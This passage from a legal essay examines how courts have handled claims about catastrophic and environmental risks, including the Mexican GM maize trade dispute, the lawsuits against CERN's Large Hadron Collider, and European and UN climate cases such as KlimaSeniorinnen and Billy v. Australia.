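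Scholars have argued since around 1990 about whether the precautionary principle is general law. Philippe Sands, Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale are among those who think it is. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, agree, and conclude that the principle is part of what obliges states to regulate AI. Pierre-Marie Dupuy and John McGinnis are among the sceptics, and a common reason for doubt is that versions of the principle differ so much. This is a good point, because state practice widely supports a version under which uncertainty does not forbid protective measures, but there is much less support for one that requires such measures or makes the developer of a technology prove it safe. A claimant who wants to stop somebody else's project needs the stronger version.

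### Mexico's maize

In February 2023 Mexico's president banned modified maize in tortillas and tortilla dough, and ordered government agencies to replace it gradually in animal feed and other foods. The policy followed years of campaigning and litigation by a Mexican movement against planting modified maize, according to *Analysis of Dec. 20, 2024 Final Report in USMCA case* by IATP, an American farm policy institute. IATP had signed one of the briefs that the WTO panel set aside.

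The United States sued Mexico under the North American trade agreement, which contains rules much like those of the SPS Agreement. The panel let nine non-governmental organisations submit written views. In December 2024, it ruled for the United States on all seven claims. Mexico had argued that it wanted zero risk because Mexicans eat so much maize. The panel accepted that a country may choose zero risk, but held that it still needs a proper risk assessment. Mexico had offered a database of scientific literature without analysing its contents.

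The planned replacement in feed and processed food had no start date, and American maize exports to Mexico reached record levels while the case was running. The panel still held that the agreement covered the plan, because the plan sent "a powerful signal to the market" and might affect trade. The agreement covers any measure that may affect trade, so exporters could complain about a restriction that had not yet cost them anything, without showing how likely or how close their losses were. The neighbours of the Swiss reactors, by contrast, had to prove an imminent danger before a court would hear them.

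Mexico had 45 days to comply or reach a settlement. The Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn* explains that if Mexico did neither, the United States could have suspended trade benefits of equivalent value. In February 2025 Mexico declared the disputed provisions without effect. A month later it amended its constitution to forbid the planting of modified maize. The ruling concerned imports and did not prevent this ban.

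### Appeals that nobody can hear

A government that loses at the WTO today can escape the ruling more easily, because it can block the panel's report by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer has any members. The United States blocked new appointments, accusing the body of exceeding its powers, and the last member's term ended in 2020. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a dispute with the EU over nickel exports.

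The EU, China, Canada, Japan and some other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. The United States has not joined them. If the dispute over modified crops arose again, Canada could obtain a binding result against the EU, but the United States could do so only if the EU chose not to appeal.

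## The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Mexico lost the maize dispute because it had not produced a proper risk assessment. In the collider cases two detailed assessments existed, but the organisation that wanted to run the experiment had commissioned both.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped machine, 27 kilometres around, about 100 metres below the French-Swiss border near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which had 20 member states in 2008. Physicists use it to smash protons together at almost the speed of light and look for new particles in the debris. In the months before it started in September 2008, a few private citizens asked courts in Switzerland, France, Germany and the United States to stop it because they believed it might destroy the Earth.

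### The feared accidents and the safety reports

The main fear was that the LHC would create microscopic black holes. In some theories, space has more than three dimensions, which would allow collisions at the LHC to squeeze enough energy into a tiny volume to make one. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy, so a hole this small should vanish almost at once. But nobody has observed this radiation. If Hawking was wrong, a hole might survive, sink into the Earth and grow by absorbing matter.

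A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter, a single one might convert the atomic nuclei it touched into more strange matter, and the process might spread through the whole planet.

CERN had these dangers reviewed twice. A group that it described as independent reported in 2003. In 2008, physicists affiliated with CERN but not working on the LHC experiments wrote a second report, which a CERN committee of 20 outside scientists endorsed. Both groups based much of their argument on cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the atmosphere, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so long ago. According to a German summary published by KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, it would take about a million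 LHC experiments to match the collisions that cosmic rays have already caused on Earth.

Critics found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while two beams colliding head-on could produce one slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast black holes too, and these stars still exist. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist and the best-known critic, replied that black holes pass through neutron stars without friction, but he did not address white dwarfs.

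### Zurich and Strasbourg

Gabriele Schröter, a German citizen living in Zurich, sued CERN there in June 2008 for endangering her life. The American law professor Eric Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the case failed because a treaty with Switzerland gives CERN immunity from Swiss courts.

In late August, opponents from Switzerland, Germany and Austria applied to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining that the experiment violated the right to life. They asked for an interim measure to stop the start-up on 10 September. According to *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a critic's blog post on Science 2.0, they named all 20 CERN member states, and the Court refused the interim measure three days after they filed. The refusal came on 29 August in a brief email that gave no reasons.

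After the refusal, the Court still had to decide on the right to life, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported, and a spokeswoman expected the proceedings to take several years. There seems to be no published record of how they ended. The Court rejects most applications in short, unpublished decisions, so this one probably ended that way. The applicants would in any case have struggled to establish victim status and to meet the imminence test from the Swiss reactor cases.

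### The suit in Hawaii

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the LHC. Sancho was a Spanish science writer, and Wagner was a retired radiation safety officer who had already tried to stop an American collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental impact of any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Winning would only have brought a pause while the agencies wrote the study.

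In 2008, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* for lack of jurisdiction. Judge Helen Gillmor considered how much the United States had paid toward the collider and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and was a non-voting observer on CERN's governing council. In earlier cases, a 10 percent share had not been enough to make a project a major federal action. The judge also rejected the plaintiffs' use of European documents on the precautionary principle because they were not part of American law.

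Gillmor wrote that the scientific debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but considered politics the right place for it. Some lawyers had hoped for a broader ruling. Cuniberti (2008) pointed out in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that Gillmor had decided only whether a federal court could hear this claim under the one statute the plaintiffs had invoked. The ruling left open whether an American state court could have heard it.

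The US government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. According to Ashley Tan's summary of the argument in a Michigan law journal, Sancho had no injury specific to him, because the event he feared could affect him only by destroying the whole world.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit agreed that Wagner lacked standing, but on other grounds. It held that he had shown only a speculative fear and no credible threat. It added that the American agencies did not control the collider, so they would not cause the Earth's destruction and a judgment against them would not prevent it. CERN was not a party, because nobody had properly served it with the complaint. The court therefore did not decide whether a credible danger to everyone would give any single person standing.

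### Two rounds in Germany

Schröter's best idea was to sue Germany instead of CERN. She said that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left. She asked the administrative court in Cologne to make the German government use its rights as a CERN member state to limit the LHC to the energy of older colliders, at least until experiments or observations had disproved the danger.

The complainant first sought an urgent order, but lost in Cologne two days before the LHC started and again on appeal. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then declared her complaint inadmissible in February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The court did not require her to wait for a decision in her main case, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before the lower courts had finished. If she was right, she would then lose her rights permanently. Other courts could apply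 this reasoning when deciding whether an applicant must first exhaust domestic remedies.

The judges also held that the greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project could lead to an event of "apocalyptic" extent, that outcome must be "practically excluded" according to current science and technology. Where there is a comprehensible possibility of such harm that scientists discuss or cannot fully exclude, the state must take precautions and must not help create the risk. Citizens have to accept only the doubts that science cannot currently test.

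Schröter's complaint failed because she had not coherently explained how the danger could arise. She relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out in theory. The judges held that the size of the feared harm could not make up for this. They distinguished the case from earlier ones about nuclear power, where both sides agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was only about whether engineers could contain it. They also said that courts should check whether the government had assessed the risk responsibly rather than decide the scientific controversy.

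This decision is more useful to future claimants than its result suggests. A claimant could get much further with a published, coherent explanation of how the catastrophe would happen, if other experts took it seriously, because the government would then have to show that the catastrophe was practically excluded.

The main case continued in Cologne, where Rössler debated two scientists representing CERN at a three-hour hearing in early 2011. The court refused to restrict the collider because the dangers were only theoretical. But the campaign group LHC Safety Review reported in *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference* that the presiding judge suggested experts discuss the two safety reports at a conference. The campaigners presented this suggestion as a call on the German government, although it was not a binding order.

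In October 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected Schröter's appeal. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes the court's reasoning that "there is no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports" and that she had presented no conclusive evidence of her own. An opponent writing for the Lifeboat Foundation complained that the court had also refused to reverse the burden of proof.

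The Münster court came closer than any other to ruling on the danger itself, and it relied on reports that CERN had commissioned. It was entitled to rely on them because nobody had given it a good reason to doubt them. By then the LHC had also been running for more than two years, though at just over half its design energy.

### Why CERN was hard to reach

Governments give international organisations immunity so that no single state, least of all the host, can control a joint project through its own courts. CERN has immunity agreements with Switzerland and France, and a 2004 protocol protects its official activities from the courts of its member states generally. The host states have also promised not to enter CERN's premises or search its archives without permission.

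In return, CERN has to provide a way to settle disputes with private parties. The Swiss agreement requires only "appropriate methods of settlement", while the French one requires arbitration for most disputes that do not concern contracts. As of 2009, Johnson had found no sign that any opponent had demanded arbitration. He thought arbitration might well be pointless, since CERN controls its form.

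In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts can respect an organisation's immunity without violating human rights. It gave weight to whether the workers had another reasonable way to protect their rights. Someone who feared the collider could have argued that an arbitration designed by CERN was not a reasonable way to protect theirs, but no court ruled on this.

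CERN could not be a defendant in Strasbourg either, because it has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. All its member states had joined, so the applicants named them instead. But a state is not normally responsible for an organisation's actions merely because it is a member. On 9 September 2008, the day before the LHC started, the Court rejected a complaint against 34 states by an employee of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. None of those states had taken part in the decision the employee was challenging. The UN's International Law Commission adopted a similar general rule in 2011, with exceptions, such as when a state uses an organisation to get around its own obligations.

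A claimant does better to challenge something the state itself does. Germany votes in the CERN Council, and Schröter's case was about how it should vote. But Germany has one vote among many, and the Council usually decides by simple majority, so a German court could not have guaranteed a limit on the collider's energy. The Bundesverfassungsgericht left open whether the state's duty to protect life applies when the danger comes from an organisation to which Germany belongs. Switzerland and France were probably better targets because they let CERN operate on their territory, but no court decided whether this made them responsible.

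Switzerland has accepted the optional clause of the International Court of Justice since 1948. Another state that shared these fears and had also accepted the clause could have tried to sue Switzerland there for allowing the experiment, but none did.

American courts were more open to CERN's opponents than the Hawaii case suggests. Johnson argues that CERN had no immunity in the United States and had enough connections with Illinois, where a laboratory near Chicago processed its data, for a court to hear a case against it. But an American judge who ordered CERN to stop the machine would have needed Swiss or French authorities to enforce the order, and CERN had immunity in both countries.

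### How a judge could assess a safety report

If a claimant had overcome all these obstacles, an American court could have held a hearing on an urgent order ten days after the defendant received notice. The judge would have had to decide in that time whether the claimant had raised serious questions, although the central paper, by Giddings and Mangano, was hard to understand even for physicists from other fields.

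Johnson examines the tools judges usually use to assess scientific disputes and finds that each of them fails here. Judges normally rely on experts, but the experts in this dispute had a personal stake, since those on one side feared for their careers and those on the other feared for their lives. American judges also screen expert evidence by asking whether a theory is testable and generally accepted. However, the only decisive test of the critics' theory was the experiment they wanted to stop. General acceptance among particle physicists also proves little when the critics claim that those physicists have misjudged their own experiment.

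Cost-benefit analysis fails because small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. Richard Posner, an American judge, had estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would bring $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $1.7 billion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year over ten years, and the present cost of human extinction at $500 trillion:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

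Posner therefore suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with equally defensible ones, putting the benefits at $3.0 billion and the cost of extinction at $180 trillion, and calculated a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

Johnson proposes that judges who cannot check the physics should examine the people and institutions behind the safety claim. They should look for four kinds of weakness: defective theoretical groundings, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. Judges regularly answer similar questions, such as whether a witness had a reason to distort the truth, or whether an accountant was careless, without being able to do the accounts themselves.

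CERN would have had a mixed result. Its theoretical grounding had changed. In 2003 the scientists ruled out danger from black holes by relying on Hawking radiation, which had never been observed, and they did not have a detailed answer in case Hawking was wrong until 2008. This change could have counted against them because their earlier reassurance needed correcting, or in their favour because they had corrected it. The scientific work looked good, since *Physical Review D*, a leading journal, published the analysis of white dwarfs and neutron stars after peer review, while the usual journals rejected Rössler's paper.

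A judge considering credulity and neglect would ask whether anyone with the power to stop the collider had tested CERN's assurances. The German government assessed the risk, but Schröter says it merely adopted the prevailing view.

CERN's safety case was weakest on bias. Mangano, who worked at CERN, helped write both the 2008 safety report and the analysis it relied on. By then CERN had spent years and billions of dollars on the collider. The physicists obviously did not want to destroy the Earth, but people can sincerely believe a convenient argument. Astrophysicists with nothing to gain from the LHC could have checked the argument about stars, and a court could have asked whether any had.

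### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why the quality of a safety argument matters so much. A scientist who calculates a tiny probability of disaster has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that it is not:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

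Here X is the disaster and A means the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the probability that the argument has a serious flaw in its theory, model or calculations, and P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if it has such a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 such arguments is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are all invented. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The second amount is a hundred times larger, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the scientists made a mistake.

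| | P(X\|A) | P(not A) | P(X\|not A) | P(X), rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Report gives a lower risk | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flaw is less likely | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million |
| Disaster is very unlikely even with a flaw | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

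In the second row, the report gives a risk a thousand times lower, but the total barely changes. Making a flaw less likely lowers the total far more. A second safety argument could produce the figure in the third row if it also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and was completely independent of the first. In practice, two arguments often share authors or assumptions, so the improvement is smaller.

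Experts have miscalculated the effects of dangerous experiments before. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and fallout reached inhabited islands. The bomb's designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute little to the explosion.

The main difficulty with using the formula against the LHC is that nobody knows P(X|not A), in the last row. A mistake in a proof of safety does not make an experiment dangerous, and most experiments would be harmless even if nobody had written a safety report. A claimant who shows that CERN's authors were biased has given a reason to raise P(not A), but still has to explain why the machine might destroy the Earth.

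### Whether weak claims could stop good science

One objection to Johnson's approach is that every large laboratory would fail it to some degree, because the people who understand an experiment best usually work on it or depend on those who do. Opponents could therefore always allege bias. The Bundesverfassungsgericht cautioned that if courts accepted untestable warnings, people could invent one against any research project they disliked. Physicists supporting the US government in the Hawaii appeal, including two Nobel laureates, called the claim purely speculative and not credible, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief.

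This is a strong objection if evidence of bias is enough to stop an experiment, but it is much weaker if the claimant must first meet the German requirement to present a coherent mechanism and address the counterevidence. Schröter did not meet it. Rainer Plaga, a German physicist who posted a paper on dangerous black holes in August 2008, might have come closer, because he used the same kind of physics as CERN. A judge would still have had to consider the reply from Giddings and Mangano, who claimed within weeks that he had used his equations inconsistently.

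Some American judges have been willing to act on small risks to life. In a 1946 case about a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway, an appeal court wrote that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would rule out almost any new technology.

A judge who doubts a safety report can restrict the experiment without banning it. The judge can order a review by scientists whom the laboratory neither employs nor selects, and limit the machine to energies already in use elsewhere until the review is finished. This would have delayed the LHC's research very little, because an electrical fault damaged the machine nine days after it started and it did not run again for fourteen months.

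## Climate complaints by individuals and associations

The collider's opponents failed mainly because they could not explain convincingly how the danger would arise. People who brought climate complaints could rely on findings that their governments had accepted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. But climate change affects everyone, so hardly anyone could show that it affected them in particular.

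On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, sitting as a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, decided three climate cases. It rejected two, one brought by a former French mayor and one by six young people in Portugal. In the third, it rejected the complaints of four Swiss women but admitted their association's complaint and ruled in the association's favour.

### The test for individuals

The association, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, has more than 2,000 female members, whose average age is 73. From 2016, the association and the four women asked the Swiss authorities to do more to cut greenhouse gas emissions, because heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. Neither the authorities nor the Swiss courts examined whether the country's policy was adequate. The courts thought there was still time to keep warming below the critical limit.

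In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had to adapt its rule that a state's act or omission must directly affect the applicant, or create a real risk of doing so. Almost anyone could say this about climate change. The judges feared that admitting everybody would draw courts too far into general climate policy. If they admitted too few people, even obvious failures by a government might never come before them. They settled on a test with two parts:

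1. The applicant must be highly exposed to the adverse effects of climate change, so that the government's action or inaction has significant consequences for that person, or creates a significant risk of them.
2. There must be a pressing need to protect the applicant individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The Court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Three had submitted medical records and described how they suffered in heatwaves. The fourth had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. The judges accepted that heatwaves affected the women's quality of life, but found no critical illness that would worsen despite the measures available in Switzerland and reasonable personal precautions.

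Someone who feared a technology that might kill everyone could meet the second part quite easily, since no personal precaution would help. The first part would be much harder, because the Court also considers how probable and remote the harm is, and whether the risk is local or general. A severely ill person has a better chance in a climate case. Mex Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis who says he needs a wheelchair when the temperature reaches 25°C, applied to the Court in 2021.

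The former mayor, Damien Carême, complained that France's climate policy exposed his home in Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town near Dunkirk, to flooding. The Court held that he was not a victim because, by the time it ruled, he had moved to Brussels and no longer owned or rented a home in the town. He could not complain for the town either, because public authorities have no right to apply to the Court. Grande-Synthe had already won its own case in France, where the highest administrative court ordered the government in 2021 to take further measures.

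### Why the Court admitted the association

The Court held that KlimaSeniorinnen could not itself be a victim of heatwaves, because an association cannot suffer harm to its health, but that it could represent people who might be victims. The judges reasoned that climate cases are complicated and expensive, and that people can sometimes defend their interests only through an association. They also gave weight to the people who will suffer most in future and have little influence on decisions today. Finally, they cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, which gives environmental organisations wide access to national courts.

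To bring a climate case, an association must:

- be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there
- have the defence of the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country as a dedicated purpose under its statutes
- be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people there who face specific threats or adverse effects from climate change

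The Court also considers whether the association is non-profit, how it governs itself and how many people it represents. It does not require any of those people to pass the test for individuals. KlimaSeniorinnen could therefore complain about a danger to its members even though the four members who applied in their own names failed that test.

The European Court of Human Rights found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It interpreted that article as including a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change. Swiss law had required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020 compared with 1990, but the average cut between 2013 and 2020 was about 11 percent. When the judges adopted their ruling in February 2024, Switzerland had no binding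 targets for 2025 to 2030.

Switzerland had also never calculated a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide it could still emit. The association had estimated one by giving every person in the world an equal share of emissions from 2020 onwards. By that estimate, Switzerland would have 0.44 billion tonnes left for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and would use them up by around 2034 under its own targets.

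The judges also unanimously found a violation of Article 6, because the Swiss courts had not seriously examined the association's case. People living near two Swiss reactors had sought a court hearing under the same article in the 1990s and lost.

### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against admitting the association's complaint. He shared the other judges' concern about climate change but thought the majority had "tried to run before it could walk".

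Eicke would have relaxed the rules if no individual could ever satisfy them in a climate case, but the majority had not said this. It had rejected the four women's complaints for lack of evidence, which implied that people with better evidence could succeed, so he saw no need for associations to bring cases instead. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, also finds the Court's approach inconsistent.

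Eicke's logic is sound, but in practice people ill enough to pass the test may not live long enough to get a judgment. One of the four women died while the case was pending, and her son had to continue it. An association can outlive its members and act for people whom climate change will harm decades from now.

Eicke also argued that the majority had created the public-interest claim it said it was avoiding, because an association can act for people who are not its members and need not be victims. He was largely right. The conditions exclude foreign groups with no right to act in the country and groups that represent nobody in particular, but a well-run national organisation that defends people affected by climate change should qualify.

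His doubts about the Court's expertise are less convincing. He pointed out that 21 specialists had reviewed Switzerland's 2022 emissions submission to the UN, and that the Court had no comparable staff. But the majority did not attempt such a review. It declined to settle the parties' disagreement over studies of Swiss policy because it could find a violation from missing targets and a missing carbon budget. Judges can check whether a government has done this technical work without being able to do it themselves.

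Eicke was also uneasy that the majority counted against Switzerland the gap left when Swiss voters rejected a stricter climate law in 2021. The Swiss government said the voters had objected to the proposed means, not the goal. Eicke would have found only that Switzerland had denied the four women access to a court, which would have let Swiss judges assess the evidence first.

### Claims against foreign states

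Six applicants in Portugal, some of them children, complained in 2020 about heatwaves and wildfires, which they blamed on the emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The Convention protects people outside a state's territory only in exceptional situations, and the applicants asked for a further exception for climate change.

In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that states control the emissions from their territory, that these emissions contribute to harm among people abroad who cannot vote in those states, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". It nevertheless refused to create an exception that would extend states' jurisdiction to those people, because states would then owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

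This refusal would probably apply to other catastrophic risks too, since an applicant can hardly make a stronger claim about a danger than that it threatens humankind's existence. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) concludes that people outside a state's territory cannot bring climate cases of this kind against that state. A comment on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, describes the outcome as predictable from the Court's earlier decisions.

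The claim against Portugal, the only remaining state, failed because the applicants had not gone to court there first, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* explains. They argued that they had no adequate remedy, but Portuguese law allows public-interest claims over the environment, and the Court was unwilling to examine the matter before a Portuguese judge had.

The European Court of Human Rights left open whether the applicants could have created a link to a foreign state by first suing in that state's own courts. A resident of Portugal could try this in Germany, for example, where the Federal Constitutional Court examined complaints from residents of Bangladesh and Nepal in 2021, though it rejected them. A later application to the European Court would have a poor chance, because that court held in 2022 that proceedings in France had not brought French families detained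 in Syria under French jurisdiction.

### Three complaints to UN committees

The UN committees that hear complaints under human rights treaties have been more willing to relax these rules, although their decisions are not formally binding.

Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a Pacific state made up mostly of low-lying atolls. He asked for asylum in New Zealand because rising seas were making his home uninhabitable, but New Zealand refused and deported him in 2015. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, published in January 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee found his complaint admissible. It held that climate change can make it unlawful to deport someone, and that life in a country may become intolerable well before the sea covers it. The Committee still ruled against him, with two members dissenting, because it thought the 10 to 15 years before Kiribati might become uninhabitable left time to protect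 its people.

Everyone in Kiribati faced the same danger, but New Zealand's decision to deport Teitiota affected him personally, so he could challenge it. Someone who had stayed in Kiribati would have had no such decision to challenge.

In *Sacchi*, sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. In 2021 the Committee held that a state can be responsible for children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions and the harm is foreseeable, a step the European Court later refused to take. The Committee also accepted that the children had sufficiently shown, for the purpose of admissibility, that climate change had harmed them personally. But it declared the complaints inadmissible because the children had not first sued in any of the five countries. They had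 argued that suing would take too long, and the Committee answered that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse anyone from trying it.

The third complaint, *Billy v. Australia*, succeeded. Eight adults from islands in the Torres Strait and six of their children described flooded graves and gardens spoiled by salt water. Australia objected that the complainants had not first gone to its courts, but the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that no effective remedy existed there, since Australia's highest court had ruled that the state owed no duty of care in such matters. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home, private and family life and to their culture by failing to protect the islands in time, for instance with sea walls. It did not find a violation of the right to life, because there was still time for protective measures.

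The six cases compare as follows:

| Case | Did the applicants count as affected? | Could they complain about foreign states? | Had they used national courts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KlimaSeniorinnen | The women did not; the association could represent others | Not at issue | Yes | Violation |
| Carême | No | Not at issue | Yes | Inadmissible |
| Duarte Agostinho | Not decided | No | No | Inadmissible |
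| Teitiota | Yes | Not at issue | Yes | No violation |
| Sacchi | Yes | Yes | No | Inadmissible |
| Billy | Yes | Not at issue | No effective remedy existed | Violation |

A complaint against a foreign state might succeed if it could rely on the most generous answer to each legal question, but the applicants would first have to sue in that state's courts or prove that doing so was pointless.

### Toxic waste near Naples

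In January 2025 the European Court had to decide whether its new rule on associations covered dangers other than climate change. The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), an area around Naples and Caserta where about 2.9 million people live and where criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and in 1996 a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates.

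In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints from five local associations because the rule from the Swiss case applies only to climate change. It found no other special reason to admit them, since their members could have applied themselves, as some other residents had.

Associations concerned about a different global danger could still argue that their situation is closer to the Swiss case than to the Italian one. The Court justified the climate rule partly because climate change concerns all of humankind and burdens future generations, which was much less true of waste in one Italian region. But it also limited the rule to "this specific context", so an association would have to persuade the Court to extend it.

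The individual applicants who lived in the officially listed municipalities did much better. The Court unanimously found a violation, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025). Italy argued that the applicants had not proved that the pollution caused their illnesses, but the Court held that they did not have to. The right to life applied because they faced a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk, and scientific uncertainty about the effect on each person did not remove the state's duty to act. Heri (2025) describes this as a risk-based approach to causation.

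Much of this reasoning depends on pollution that had already occurred. Nobody disputed that the waste contained substances that can kill, and only their effect on a particular person was uncertain. The judges considered the risk imminent because the applicants had long lived among pollution that had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades". Before a reactor accident, by contrast, the neighbours have not been exposed to anything and may never be.

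The European Court of Human Rights also held that the authorities had a duty to investigate the risk, and could not use their failure to investigate as proof that they had no duty. Applicants could use this argument even before an accident, against a government that licensed a dangerous technology without studying it. They would still need evidence that the government knew, or should have known, of a credible danger to them, as Italy had for many years.

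The Court gave Italy two years to carry out detailed measures, including an overall strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform. It had considered the issues in the Swiss case too complex for such specific orders, and left Switzerland to choose the measures under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments.

### Norway's oil licences

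Greenpeace Nordic, the Norwegian group Nature and Youth and six young activists challenged licences Norway issued in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. They lost in Norway's Supreme Court in December 2020, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *ECtHR finds no violation in climate case against Norway*, and then applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

In its ruling of 28 October 2025, the European Court admitted the complaints of the two associations but not those of the activists, who had provided no medical evidence for the anxiety they said climate change caused them. Heri and Jamali (2025) report in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the Court then unanimously found no violation of the right to private and family life. The Court also rejected claims about discrimination and Indigenous rights.

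The associations nevertheless gained a useful rule. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state that makes a decision that affects the climate must assess the environmental impact honestly, fully and in good time, using the best available science. For oil and gas projects, the assessment must include the emissions from burning the fuel, even if it is burned abroad. Norway had postponed part of this work until companies applied to start production, and the Court accepted the delay because the government could still refuse permission at that stage.

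Norway's licences allowed companies only to look for oil. Any climate harm depended on the companies finding oil, getting permission to extract it and selling it to someone who burned it. The Court still examined whether Norway had properly assessed the climate effects of those later steps. This could help associations challenge an early step in a dangerous project, but so far only where the danger is climate change.

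### Switzerland's response

In June 2024 the Swiss parliament called on the government to give the ruling no further effect, saying that the country's climate policy was already sufficient. In August the government announced that it had met the Court's requirements through a revised climate law with targets up to 2030. Parliament had passed that law in March, less than four weeks before the judgment, so it cannot have been a response to the ruling. The government also objected to letting associations bring climate cases.

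According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee of Ministers found that Switzerland had still not done enough and asked for another report in 2026. Eicke had warned that litigation would give people false hope and distract governments from climate policy. The Swiss response supports his warning about false hope more than his warning about distraction, since the new law went ahead anyway.

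## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

While older Swiss women and young people in Portugal were trying to prove that climate change affected them in particular, several governments, mostly of small countries, asked three other courts for advisory opinions on it. To do so, they did not have to prove an injury or name a defendant. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in May 2024, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) answered in July 2025.

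### The law of the sea tribunal

The quickest route was through ITLOS. The law of the sea convention does not expressly allow the full tribunal to give advisory opinions, but the tribunal's rules do, if a treaty related to the convention's purposes provides for the request. The 2021 treaty that established the commission of small island states provides for such requests, so the commission could file one without anyone else's vote. It had six members when it filed its request on 12 December 2022, according to BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. China and a few other states doubted that the tribunal could answer, but the judges unanimously found that it could.

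This route is open only for questions about the sea, so the commission had to present greenhouse gases as marine pollution. The convention defines pollution as putting "substances or energy" into the sea with harmful effects. The tribunal accepted that emissions add both, since carbon dioxide makes the water more acidic and traps heat that warms it.

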